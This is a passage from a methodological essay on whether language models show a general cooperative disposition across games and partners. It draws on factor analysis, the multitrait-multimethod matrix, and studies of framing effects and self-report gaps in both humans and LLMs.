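Here *G* is the general factor, *S* is a specific factor shared only by tests of the same kind, and *G* and *S* are independent. With *a* and *b* both at 0.55, tests of different kinds correlate at *a*² = 0.30 and tests of the same kind at *a*² + *b*² = 0.60.

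| Model | General factor | What the correlations should look like |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | The only thing the tests share | Every correlation is a product of two loadings |
| Correlated factors | None | Tests of the same kind correlate more than their links with other kinds imply |
| Higher-order | Acts on tests through the narrower factors | As above, and the correlations between the narrower factors are themselves products of loadings |
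| Bifactor | Acts on each test directly | Tests of the same kind share something beyond the general factor, in amounts that can differ from test to test |

The last three models reproduce Group 2 exactly, so we can't tell from these four tests which is right. Even a much larger study can leave the question open. In the model that Weis and Süß reported in their 2005 chapter, social understanding correlated at 0.45 with social memory and 0.50 with social knowledge, and memory and knowledge correlated at 0.42. The method we used for the faces test gives loadings of 0.73, 0.61 and 0.68 on a general social intelligence. But three correlations are just enough to calculate three loadings, so none are left to test the model. A general social intelligence that accounts for 54 percent of the variance in understanding, 38 percent in memory and 47 percent in knowledge fits the data just as well as three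 related abilities with no general ability above them.

A bifactor model, by contrast, has so many adjustable loadings that it can fit chance patterns. Meyer and colleagues describe two safeguards: the specific factor's variance must differ from zero, and adding the factor must significantly improve the fit.

Research on face processing shows that the answer can also depend on how researchers score the tests. One team gave 11 tasks to samples of 151 and 209 people. On difficult tasks, where people differ in accuracy, face perception and face memory formed separate factors, distinct from general ability. On easy tasks, where almost everyone answers correctly and people differ only in speed, a single factor covered faces and other objects, so these tasks alone would have given no evidence of a separate ability for faces.

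The choice of statistical model affects what a total score means. If we add up the scores on the four tests in Group 2, the bifactor model attributes 55 percent of the variance in the total to the general factor, 27 percent to the two specific factors and 18 percent to the remainders. Suppose the test-takers were language models and the four tests were two games with AI partners and two with people. There would be a general disposition in the statistical sense, and it would account for more than half of the variance in the total. But a model's score in one game with an AI partner would correlate at only 0.30 with its score in a game with a person. We could therefore find a general factor and still be unable to predict well from one kind of partner to the other.

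### Eighty-seven studies together

Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, combined 2,322 correlations from 87 studies with about 24,600 participants. They included only tests with right and wrong answers, not questionnaires about one's own social skills. People-centred tests covered social intelligence, emotional intelligence and personal intelligence, which is the ability to understand personality. Thing-centred tests covered numbers, shapes and abstract patterns. Vocabulary and reading tests formed a mixed group, because we use words to think about both people and things.

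| Tests compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| People-centred with people-centred | 0.43 |
| People-centred with mixed | 0.36 |
| People-centred with thing-centred | 0.29 |
| Thing-centred with thing-centred | 0.74 |

These results favour separate groups of abilities, as in Group 2, but the people-centred tests correlate much less strongly with one another than the thing-centred tests do. With a correlation of 0.43, one people-centred test accounts for about 18 percent of the variance in another, compared with 55 percent for thing-centred tests.

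The tests in this group correlate weakly with one another, mainly because of the social intelligence tests. Those tests correlated at 0.33 with one another and at 0.23 with tests of emotional intelligence. Their correlation with vocabulary and general knowledge was slightly higher, at 0.38, though the margins of error for 0.33 and 0.38 overlap. These results count against Thorndike's view, which requires social tests to correlate strongly with one another. They also count against Wechsler's view that social intelligence is only general intelligence applied in a social setting. If he were right, social tests would correlate with academic tests about as strongly as academic tests do with one another. Their correlations are much weaker, except for one of 0.78 with reading and writing, which comes from a single study.

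The tests may simply have been poor. Reliability averaged 0.63 for social intelligence, with a range from 0.10 to 0.98, compared with 0.74 for emotional and 0.87 for personal intelligence. Bryan and Mayer corrected for this with the standard formula

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

If two social tests each have a reliability of 0.63, correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.21 to 0.33. The correction removes a bias, but it also magnifies chance error. With 100 participants, chance can easily shift an observed correlation by 0.10. If both tests have a reliability of 0.10, the correction multiplies that error by ten, to 1.0. The average over many studies is more trustworthy than any one corrected figure, but the correction doesn't help when a test reliably measures the wrong thing.

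The narrower skill of judging other people accurately does not seem to be a single ability either. In Bryan and Mayer's data, tests of recognising emotions from faces, voices and bodies correlated at 0.57 with one another, and general tests of emotional intelligence correlated at 0.52 with one another. The correlation between the two sets was only 0.33. Weis and Süß describe an even weaker link in a 1998 study by Davies and colleagues. Participants rated emotions in photographed faces and also watched videos of people interacting, then judged such things as how those people were related. Scores on the two tasks correlated at −0.09.

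Emotional and personal intelligence seem much more closely related, with a correlation of 0.70, but that figure is based on only three correlations and 352 people. Mayer also helped create the most widely used test of emotional intelligence, so results from other researchers would be especially useful.

Bryan and Mayer then used a hierarchical model to analyse the average correlations between six abilities. All six loaded on a general factor, with loadings from 0.33 for visual and spatial reasoning to 0.89 for reading and writing. Emotional and personal intelligence also shared a separate factor, but social intelligence grouped with reading and writing.

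I would not put much weight on this last result.

The result depends heavily on the 0.78 correlation between social intelligence and reading, which comes from one study of 646 people. The correlations came from different groups of people, and Bryan and Mayer used averages for pairs of abilities that had no data. The software also had to adjust a loading that came out above 1, which is impossible here because a factor can't explain more than all of a test's variance.

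### Correlations without a common cause

Even when one factor fits perfectly, there may be no single ability behind it. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed this in 1916. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent elements, such as knowing a certain word or noticing a raised eyebrow, and a test score is the sum of whichever elements the test uses. Two tests then correlate because they share elements:

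correlation = shared elements / √(elements in test 1 × elements in test 2).

If the faces test uses a random 64 of the 100 elements and the situations test uses a random 49, they will share 0.64 × 0.49 × 100, or about 31.4 elements, on average. Their correlation is then 31.4/√(64 × 49) = 0.56, as in Group 1. If the vocabulary test uses a random 36 and the numbers test a random 25, the other five correlations also match on average. Factor analysis would produce one factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, although every element is narrow and independent of the rest. The loadings would reflect only how many elements each test uses.

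Network models offer another explanation, in which abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more conversations, and from them learns about people and picks up new words. In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues showed mathematically that abilities that start out unrelated can become positively correlated in this way.

Cooperation scores could correlate across games because models differ in their general concern for partners, or because several games might reward the same narrow habits, such as copying the partner's last move or splitting things equally. In the second case, a model with more of these habits would score higher across the games without having any general concern for its partners.

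Defenders of general factors reply that a factor can be useful whatever produces it. An employer who wants to predict job performance doesn't need to know whether general intelligence is one thing or many. This is a good reply when the new situation resembles the old ones, but it is weaker when the situation changes, because a score made up of many elements predicts well only where the same elements matter.

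They also point out that people rank almost identically on general factors from different sets of intelligence tests, which suggests that the factor doesn't depend on the choice of tests. But we would expect this under Thomson's account too, since any large and varied set of tests will use most of the elements. Experiments can better separate the two explanations. If a single ability lies behind the scores in Group 1, raising it should improve scores on all four tests, with the largest gain on faces and the smallest on numbers. If the tests only share elements, practising one element should improve scores only on the tests that use it.

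### Ability and tendency

The statistical methods used to study social intelligence also apply to cooperativeness, but the findings may not, because social intelligence is an ability and a cooperative disposition is a trait. In *Quantifying social performance*, Wild, Cutler and Bachorowski (2023) distinguish abilities, which concern a person's best performance, from traits, which concern typical performance. In their example, the depth of someone's closest friendship shows their best performance, while the friendliness that acquaintances usually see shows their typical performance.

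Ability tests have right answers, and almost everyone tries to get them. A higher score therefore means better performance on every test, which makes positive correlations likely. Choices in games have no such common direction. Refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game, for example, could be cooperative or uncooperative, depending on the player's motive. The positive correlations among mental abilities therefore give us little reason to expect the same among cooperative choices.

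A score can also mix ability with disposition. *SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 153 branching stories in which a language model plays the main character and chooses what to say in pursuit of a social goal. It also includes separate questions about which remark shows a particular skill, such as persuasion. The best models trailed the average person by only 3.2 percentage points in Chinese and 4.6 in English on the skill questions, but by 23.8 and 17.2 points on reaching the goal. The models preferred kind and helpful remarks even when these made them fail, so some of the larger gap may reflect disposition rather than ability. The 19 models tested are now old, and only 20 graduate students supplied the human scores.

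The opposite problem arises when a model is supposed to cooperate but lacks the skill. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Two agents share a virtual room with two boxes, and only one agent knows which box holds a reward. The informed agent is told either to help the other agent find the reward or to mislead it. The agents can move, turn and change their facial expressions for ten rounds, and can also talk in three of them. The box nearer to the uninformed agent then opens.

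In half of the trials, the informed agent was also instructed to consider what its partner believed. This should matter most in the competitive version, where an agent that ignores its partner's beliefs will walk toward the reward and reveal its location, while one that considers them should lead its partner to the empty box. Each model played 200 trials, and the instruction made no reliable difference to any of the vision-language models.

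The models failed in two ways. Most did not move and look in a consistent direction, so they gave their partner little information. InternVL-14B, one of the larger models, did signal clearly when it was supposed to help, but the other agent's choice of box hardly depended on those signals. A comparison system with a component built to track beliefs avoided both failures. Its partner usually followed its signals when it was not modelling beliefs, and tended to choose the opposite box when it was trying to deceive.

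Yan and colleagues interpret this as a gap between understanding beliefs and acting on them. The prompt gave each agent a structured description of beliefs and observations, but the main results measure only behaviour, so they don't show how well each model understood its partner. The study had no human players and used open models with at most 15 billion parameters. These are small by current standards, and larger models may do better.

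Further training had mixed effects on social action. When the researchers trained two of the models to imitate the comparison system, both got worse at the cooperative version, but the smaller one's success rate on the version that called for deception rose from about 0.4 to 0.7.

In the cooperative trials, an agent instructed to help could still leave its partner at the wrong box. A researcher who saw only the outcome might record a lack of cooperation, even if the agent had tried to help but did not know how to guide its partner to the right box.

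## How a shared test format can pass for a shared trait

Two tests can correlate because they measure the same trait, or because they measure different traits in the same way. Some people agree with almost any statement. They will score high on a questionnaire about kindness and on one about ambition if agreeing earns points on both, so the scores can correlate even if kind people are no more ambitious than anyone else.

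Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to tell these explanations apart. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. The values below are part of their invented example, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | A, method 1 | B, method 1 | A, method 2 | B, method 2 |
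|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A, method 1 | (0.89) | | | |
| Trait B, method 1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| Trait A, method 2 | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| Trait B, method 2 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero. Here both of these correlations are 0.57.
2. They should correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method, which here correlate at 0.22.
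3. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. Here 0.57 is above the 0.51 for method 1 but below the 0.68 for method 2.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. Checking this takes at least three traits.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity. A researcher who used only method 2 would see the correlation of 0.68 between A and B and might conclude that they are nearly the same trait.

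Real data often look worse. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske re-examined, students' ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

Another of their examples closely resembles the question about language models. Burwen and Campbell looked for a general attitude toward authority that covers both fathers and bosses. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes toward the two correlated at 0.64. But attitude toward fathers in the interview correlated at only 0.19 with attitude toward bosses on a checklist, and attitude toward fathers on the checklist correlated at 0.08 with attitude toward bosses in the interview. The two measures of attitude toward bosses correlated at −0.10. The checklist was unreliable, which probably explains some of this, but the 0.64 on its own would have been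 very misleading evidence of a general attitude.

Social intelligence was their classic example of a construct that failed. They took three parts of the George Washington test (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states) and paired each with a similar exercise from an academic test. The three social parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with their academic counterparts.

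Campbell and Fiske then rearranged the same numbers, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social and academic content as two methods of measuring them. Comprehension and vocabulary now showed some validity. Whether something counts as a trait or a method therefore depends on the question. A researcher looking for general cooperativeness can treat AI and human partners as two methods of measuring it, while one who suspects that models have separate dispositions toward AIs and people can treat those dispositions as two traits.

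### The arithmetic of a shared format

We can add the test format to the earlier formula for a score:

*x* = *tT* + *mM* + *e*.

Here *T* is the trait and *M* is the test-taker's response to the format, such as a habit of choosing the first option. Their loadings are *t* and *m*, and *e* is the remainder. The score, the trait and the format response all have a standard deviation of 1, and *T*, *M* and *e* are independent. Multiplying two such scores and averaging over the test-takers gives their correlation:

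*t*₁*t*₂ × (correlation between traits) + *m*₁*m*₂ × (correlation between formats).

Suppose every test has a trait loading of 0.5 and a format loading of 0.6. The trait then accounts for 25 percent of the variance, the format for 36 percent and the remainder for 39 percent. If two traits correlate at 0.2 and two formats are unrelated, the results are:

| Pair of tests | Trait part | Format part | Correlation |
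|---|---|---|---|
| Two traits, one format | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.36 × 1 = 0.36 | 0.41 |
| One trait, two formats | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.36 × 0 = 0 | 0.25 |
| Two traits, two formats | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.36 × 0 = 0 | 0.05 |

Tests of different traits correlate more strongly here than tests of the same trait, because they share a format.

Now suppose a researcher gives a group of models one prompt template. The prompt calls the partner an AI system in half of the games and a human in the other half. The payoffs, option labels and scoring stay the same. Suppose also that the models' dispositions toward AI systems and toward people are completely unrelated. The trait part is then zero, but the format part is still 0.36. **The two sets of scores correlate at 0.36 with no common disposition at all.**

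If the two dispositions were identical, the correlation would be 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. An observed correlation of 0.50 would imply that the dispositions correlate at (0.50 − 0.36)/0.25 = 0.56. But this calculation requires the loadings, which a researcher can't estimate from one template.

If the human-partner games used an unrelated format, the expected correlation would be zero for unrelated dispositions and 0.25 for identical ones. A correlation of 0.25 in this design would be better evidence of a common disposition than one of 0.36 from a single template.

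### Correcting for unreliability

Chance error can lower the correlation between two methods, and the correction that Bryan and Mayer used is meant to remove this effect. In the 1934 study, reliability was 0.82 for the courtesy ratings and 0.28 for the word-association test. The correction raises the correlation from 0.13 to 0.13/√(0.82 × 0.28) = 0.27. Low reliability therefore explains part of the low correlation, but the two measures still had little in common.

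The correction only accounts for errors that change when a test is repeated. In the worked example, repeating a test in the same format reproduces both the trait part and the format part, so the test's reliability is 0.61. For two unrelated dispositions tested in the same format, the correction raises the correlation from 0.36 to 0.36/0.61 = 0.59, although the true correlation is zero. For one trait tested in two formats, it raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.41, although the true correlation is 1.

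Running each game many more times has the same effect. Repetition is easy with models, and it averages out chance differences between runs, but it leaves the effect of a shared format unchanged. If the rest of the variation is pure chance, enough runs will raise the correlation between unrelated dispositions to 0.59, making the false result look more convincing.

Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between measures that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between measures that are as different as possible. Most studies compare measures that fall somewhere in between, so how strongly agreement between two tests supports validity depends on how different the tests are.

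### Statistical models and their troubles

Researchers have tried to estimate the trait and format parts directly. The most natural model gives every trait and every format its own factor, and lets the trait factors correlate with each other and the format factors correlate with each other. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, write that many regard this model as the conceptual gold standard, but that it often doesn't work in practice. The software may fail to find a solution or may return negative variances, which are impossible. This happens even with data simulated to fit the model.

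The worked example shows one reason. Its three correlations are 0.41, 0.25 and 0.05, and its reliability is 0.61. We produced them with traits that correlate at 0.2 and formats that are unrelated. But traits that are unrelated and formats that correlate at 0.12 give exactly the same numbers if the trait accounts for 20 percent of the variance and the format for 41 percent:

| | Traits correlate, formats don't | Formats correlate, traits don't |
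|---|---|---|
| Two traits, one format | 0.05 + 0.36 = 0.41 | 0 + 0.41 = 0.41 |
| One trait, two formats | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Two traits, two formats | 0.05 + 0 = 0.05 | 0 + 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Same test repeated | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 | 0.20 + 0.41 = 0.61 |

If the two traits were cooperation with AI systems and cooperation with people, they would have something in common according to the first column but not the second. No amount of data of this kind could show which column is right. Tests with different loadings provide more information, but only a little if the loadings are nearly equal.

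Simpler models avoid the problem by making assumptions. One assumes the formats are uncorrelated, which here means choosing the first column. Another leaves out the factor for one format. A third has no format factors and lets the remainders of tests in the same format correlate. Marsh and colleagues say experts disagree about which is best.

Marsh and colleagues return to the matrix instead. They measure each combination of trait and format with several questions, estimate the correlations without random error, and test whether the comparisons Campbell and Fiske proposed hold beyond chance. They demonstrate the method on 18,047 students, measuring five constructs, such as interest and achievement, in each of five school subjects. The approach seems sensible, but studies of language models typically include a few dozen models at most.

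A format that every test shares can look like a general factor. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. One analysis attributed 61 percent of the systematic variance to a general factor. That factor could have been either practical knowledge or skill at multiple-choice tests, since every question was multiple choice. Likewise, if a model receives every game as a short text with a payoff table, a general factor could reflect how the model handles such texts.

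Model size, like test format, may affect all the scores and so look like a shared disposition. Kearns accounted for size in ability tests by including it in the statistical model, and the dominant factor then disappeared. A study of cooperation could do the same if developers disclose their models' sizes.

### Formats in tests of language models

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) brings the matrix to the evaluation of language models, dividing an observed change into a trait part, a method part and random error. For cooperation, the method part could come from any of these features:

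| Feature of the test | How it could change a score |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire | A model may endorse any flattering description of itself |
| One-shot game | A model may give the textbook answer, which is to defect |
| Repeated game | A model may copy its partner's last move |
| Open-ended scenario | A model's usual tone may come across as cooperative |
| Cover story | A model may cooperate because the story is about friends |
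| Option labels | A model may favour the word "cooperate" or the first option |
| Scoring by an AI judge | The judge may share the model's idea of a good answer |

These features affect correlations only if models respond to them differently. If a story about friends raised cooperation rates by 50 points in some models and not at all in others, scores from any two games with that story would correlate more.

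Cover stories were among the first features researchers tested. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari combined four games with five stories, about heads of state, chief executives, industry leaders making an environmental commitment, colleagues competing for a promotion, and friends. They ran each combination 300 times per model. The story affected GPT-3.5's choices more than the payoffs did, while the payoffs mattered more for GPT-4 and, by a smaller margin, for LLaMa-2. Yet GPT-4 always cooperated when the story was about friends, whatever the game. It sometimes cited the value of a long friendship, although the rules described a single meeting.

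*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that a story about friends raises cooperation by 31 percentage points compared with one about business. This figure comes from rates reconstructed from published results, so it isn't new evidence about current models.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The study varied the story (neutral, moral or about risk), the layout of the character description in the prompt, and the layout of the game history. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each change produced when two copies of a model played each other.

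| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Layout of the character description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Layout of the game history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The story had smaller effects than in the older work, but the stories also differed, so this doesn't show that newer models are less sensitive to them. Layout had a surprisingly large effect. In self-play, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 percent of rounds with a plain version of its character and in 23.0 percent with a descriptive version of the same character. Against four programmed opponents, this change shifted its cooperation by only 27 points on average. The effect was probably larger in self-play because each copy also reacted to the other. DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly responded to the layout, and such differences between models create method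 variance.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 82 models on one dilemma in two wordings. Anyone who picks option A survives, and anyone who picks option B dies if fewer than half of all people pick B. The individual wording starts with the individual's survival, while the collective wording includes the fact that everyone survives if most people choose B. Models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with the individual wording and in 68.8 percent with the collective one.

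The wording also changed how the model families ranked. DeepSeek's models chose B the most of any family with the individual wording (25 percent) and the least with the collective wording (35 percent). Mistral's went from 0 to 100 percent. I'm not sure B should be called the cooperative choice, since everyone also survives if everyone picks A. But a researcher who called it that would draw nearly opposite conclusions about DeepSeek depending on the wording.

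Option labels can matter just as much. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), four open models played 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The three larger models cooperated in every round of the standard version, which labeled the options "Cooperate" and "Defect". They still cooperated in at least 89 percent of rounds after the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs. When the researchers then changed the labels to "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 percent.

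The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, cooperated in 2 percent of rounds in the standard version and 72 percent when the game was fully disguised. It went from the least cooperative of the four models to the most, although its rate varied a lot between runs. These models are old, and they answered without reasoning first. When Llama-3-70B reasoned step by step in the standard version, it nearly always defected. The label effect may therefore be much weaker in current reasoning models, but the study is a good reason to keep the word "cooperate" out of a test of cooperation.

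Affonso avoided this by using neutral letters. The order of the options also changed from round to round, so a preference for the first option didn't always favour cooperation and would tend to average out. Researchers could likewise use many different cover stories and layouts.

Some studies don't vary even the option labels. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the main experiment always called the options A and B and listed A first. A was the cooperative option in its prisoner's dilemma, so a model that tended to pick the first option would have looked cooperative. The paper acknowledges that this issue remains unresolved.

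The wording used to describe the partner can also affect how much a model cooperates. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models, as a percentage, how similar their partner was to them. Models cooperated less when the prompt instead gave the equivalent percentage for how different the partner was. Anyone who compares "human" with "AI" in a prompt should therefore try several descriptions of each, since a single pair could produce a difference that has little to do with the kind of partner.

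### Two questionnaires about the same trait

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) applied the matrix to 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. Each model rated how well statements such as "I value cooperation over competition" described it. The statements came from two questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44, about five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.

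The researchers repeated this with 1,250 versions of the prompt, which combined 50 short biographies, five instructions and five ways of presenting the rating scale. They then calculated the correlations separately for each model, treating each prompt version as one case. For GPT-4o, the two measures of the same trait correlated at 0.90 on average, 0.48 higher than measures of different traits. The researchers required a gap of at least 0.40. Models that weren't trained to follow instructions failed this test. In Llama 2 70B, measures of the same trait had an average correlation of 0.00, compared with 0.82 in the version trained for chat.

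These results show that some models can keep a character consistent across two questionnaires. The calculation compares prompts within one model, so it doesn't show that models differ from one another in personality. The studies that treat personas as participants have the same limitation.

The two methods were also very similar. Both were questionnaires with rating scales, so on Campbell and Fiske's continuum the 0.90 is closer to a measure of reliability than of validity. Each prompt version also used the same biography and rating scale for both questionnaires. If one way of presenting the scale led a model to choose higher numbers, it could have raised scores on both questionnaires and so increased the correlation between them. The gap between same-trait and different-trait correlations is some evidence against this explanation, because the effect should raise both kinds, but only a different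 method could show whether a model that rates itself as agreeable also acts that way.

### Twenty-five models describe themselves

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models with one another and compared what they said about themselves with what they did. Earlier studies had used human personality tests, which may be unsuitable for AI systems. Contreras instead wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 were direct statements for the models to rate and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times.

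The direct statements formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. The statements within each factor were highly consistent (reliabilities of at least 0.93), and the same factors appeared in both halves of the data.

Contreras then gave the models 20 ordinary requests and collected 2,500 replies. Three AI judges rated every reply, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how the three kinds of score correlated across models.

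| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Human and AI judges mostly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports barely correlated with either set of ratings. The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

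Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain why models' self-reports of guardedness failed to match them. The ratings had a reliability of 0.62, so even a perfect self-report would have correlated with them at no more than √0.62 = 0.79, but the observed correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. For verbosity, the human ratings had a reliability of 0.31, which limited the correlation to 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.40, or 71 percent of that maximum, but its confidence interval included zero, and self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

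The format of the questions also mattered. The direct statements and the scenarios covered the same 12 topics and both asked the model to choose a number, but how the models ranked on one was unrelated to how they ranked on the other, with an average correlation of −0.07. Some of this may be noise, since there were only five scenarios per topic.

Models' self-reports of responsiveness, which roughly means being an adaptable and engaging assistant, correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the correlation with the judges' ratings. This is a reason to be cautious about AI judges. One possible explanation is that models and judges have learned a similar idea of a good assistant that people don't entirely share.

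We can check whether a single trait could account for all three correlations. If it had loadings of *a* on self-report, *b* on the judges' ratings and *c* on the human ratings, the correlation between self-report and human ratings would be *ac*. The product of the other two correlations would be *ab* × *bc* = *b*²*ac*, which can't be larger than *ac* if the loadings are positive and at most 1. The correlation between self-report and human ratings should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31, but it was 0.18. This suggests the judges' ratings and the self-reports share something besides the trait. With 25 models, however, chance could produce a gap of this size, so Contreras treats the result as suggestive.

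### What this means for games

Contreras did not test games or cooperation, so the study can't show that cooperation games fail too. A model playing a game makes a choice with stated consequences, which is closer to behaviour than rating a sentence about itself. The 20 requests were a small sample of what models do, and responses to other requests might have matched the self-reports better.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) comes closer to cooperation by measuring altruism in 24 models. It used a word-association task, 17 forced choices between helping oneself and helping others, and a questionnaire. Some of the choices resembled a dictator game, such as keeping $10 or splitting it equally. Questionnaire scores correlated with choices at 0.36 (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66), and word-association scores correlated with choices at 0.22.

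These correlations are consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. Andric also measured only one trait, so the results can't show whether the measures share altruism or a general wish to look good. Andric prompted the models to advise a friend, so their choices may show what they recommend to others rather than what they themselves would give up.

Andric's best-known result is that models claimed to be 77.5 percent altruistic but acted altruistically 65.6 percent of the time. I wouldn't read much into that gap, because the first figure is a position on a rating scale and the second is a share of choices. A different set of choices could have produced a larger gap or none.

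Reliable scores and a clean factor are not enough to show that a set of games measures a general cooperative disposition. Contreras's questionnaire had both, but for four of the five factors its scores predicted almost nothing about how people would see the models' behaviour. Scores from games built from one template could likewise be stable from run to run and highly correlated from game to game, but unrelated to cooperation in any other format.

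A better study would measure cooperation with people and with AI systems in at least two formats, such as a game with payoffs and an open-ended task in which helping means giving something up. It would also measure another trait, such as risk-taking, in the same formats. The most informative correlation would be between cooperation with AI systems in the game and cooperation with people in the open-ended task, because these share neither the partner nor the format. If models have a general cooperative disposition, this correlation should be higher than the one between cooperation in one format and risk-taking in the other. Researchers could use AI judges to score most of the open-ended replies, but they would need people to rate a good sample from every model and both kinds of partner.

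## Whether people are cooperative across games and partners

In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand collected game decisions from more than 1,400 Americans and found that people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others. They called this general willingness to make sacrifices to benefit others the "cooperative phenotype" (a phenotype is an observable trait of an organism). People who cooperated more were no more likely to engage in norm-enforcing punishment, which means paying to reduce the earnings of someone who has behaved unfairly.

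The correlations in the 2014 study were modest. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) found a correlation of 0.31 between dictator game giving and public goods contributions in another American sample, and describes the original correlation as similar. At 0.31, behavior in one game accounts for about 10 percent of the variance in the other. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) cites a retest correlation of 0.36 from the 2014 study, where the average interval between tests was 124 days.

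Reigstad and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 7,000 people from four countries. The table shows how strongly giving in the dictator game correlated with contributions to a public good.

| Country | People who played both games | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 582 | 0.31 |
| Norway | 605 | 0.22 |
| Austria | 320 | 0.13 |
| Sweden | 199 | 0.12 |

The total of 7,000 people overstates the evidence, because most of the Norwegians played only the dictator game. The Swedish and Austrian correlations were also not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

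The Norwegians later played a prisoner's dilemma. This game is most similar to the public goods game, so those two should correlate most strongly, but their correlation was only 0.13. The correlation with the dictator game was 0.05. Some of this weakness probably comes from the design, because the prisoner's dilemma was played about four months after the other two games and offered only two options, which hides differences between people. But the Norwegians also played a second dictator game four months after the first, with a chance to punish afterwards, and even these two very similar decisions correlated at only 0.25.

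The stakes may have mattered too. Players divided 2,000 kroner in the first dictator game, but the researchers carried out only one of the 5,244 decisions, so a generous choice was very unlikely to cost a player anything.

To see whether cooperation was stable over time, Reigstad and colleagues sorted the Norwegians into three types by their first choices. Defectors gave nothing in both the dictator and public goods games, super-cooperators gave everything in both, and cooperators gave something in between. Four months later, the defectors cooperated at a rate of about 30 percent, the cooperators at 50 percent and the super-cooperators at 60 percent. The American figures were 21, 50 and 60 percent. The groups kept their order, but the defectors and super-cooperators moved a long way toward the middle.

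Reigstad and colleagues also gave each person a stability score, equal to 1 minus the absolute difference between their average cooperation in the two waves. They rated the 70.8 percent of people who scored above 0.67 as highly stable. But 56 percent would count as highly stable if everyone picked two random numbers between 0 and 1, because the chance of a difference below one third is 1 − (2/3)². Everyone would also get a perfect score if they all always gave half, even though there would be no lasting differences between them.

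### Cooperation and punishment

Two laboratory studies are more informative because each participant made a dozen kinds of decision. Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues tested roughly 200 people for *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* (2017) and about 150 for *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear* (2021). In both studies, factor analysis produced one factor for cooperation and another for punishment.

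| Decision | Cooperation, 2017 | Punishment, 2017 | Cooperation, 2021 | Punishment, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending money in the trust game | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Returning money in the trust game | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Giving to charity | 0.42 | −0.14 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
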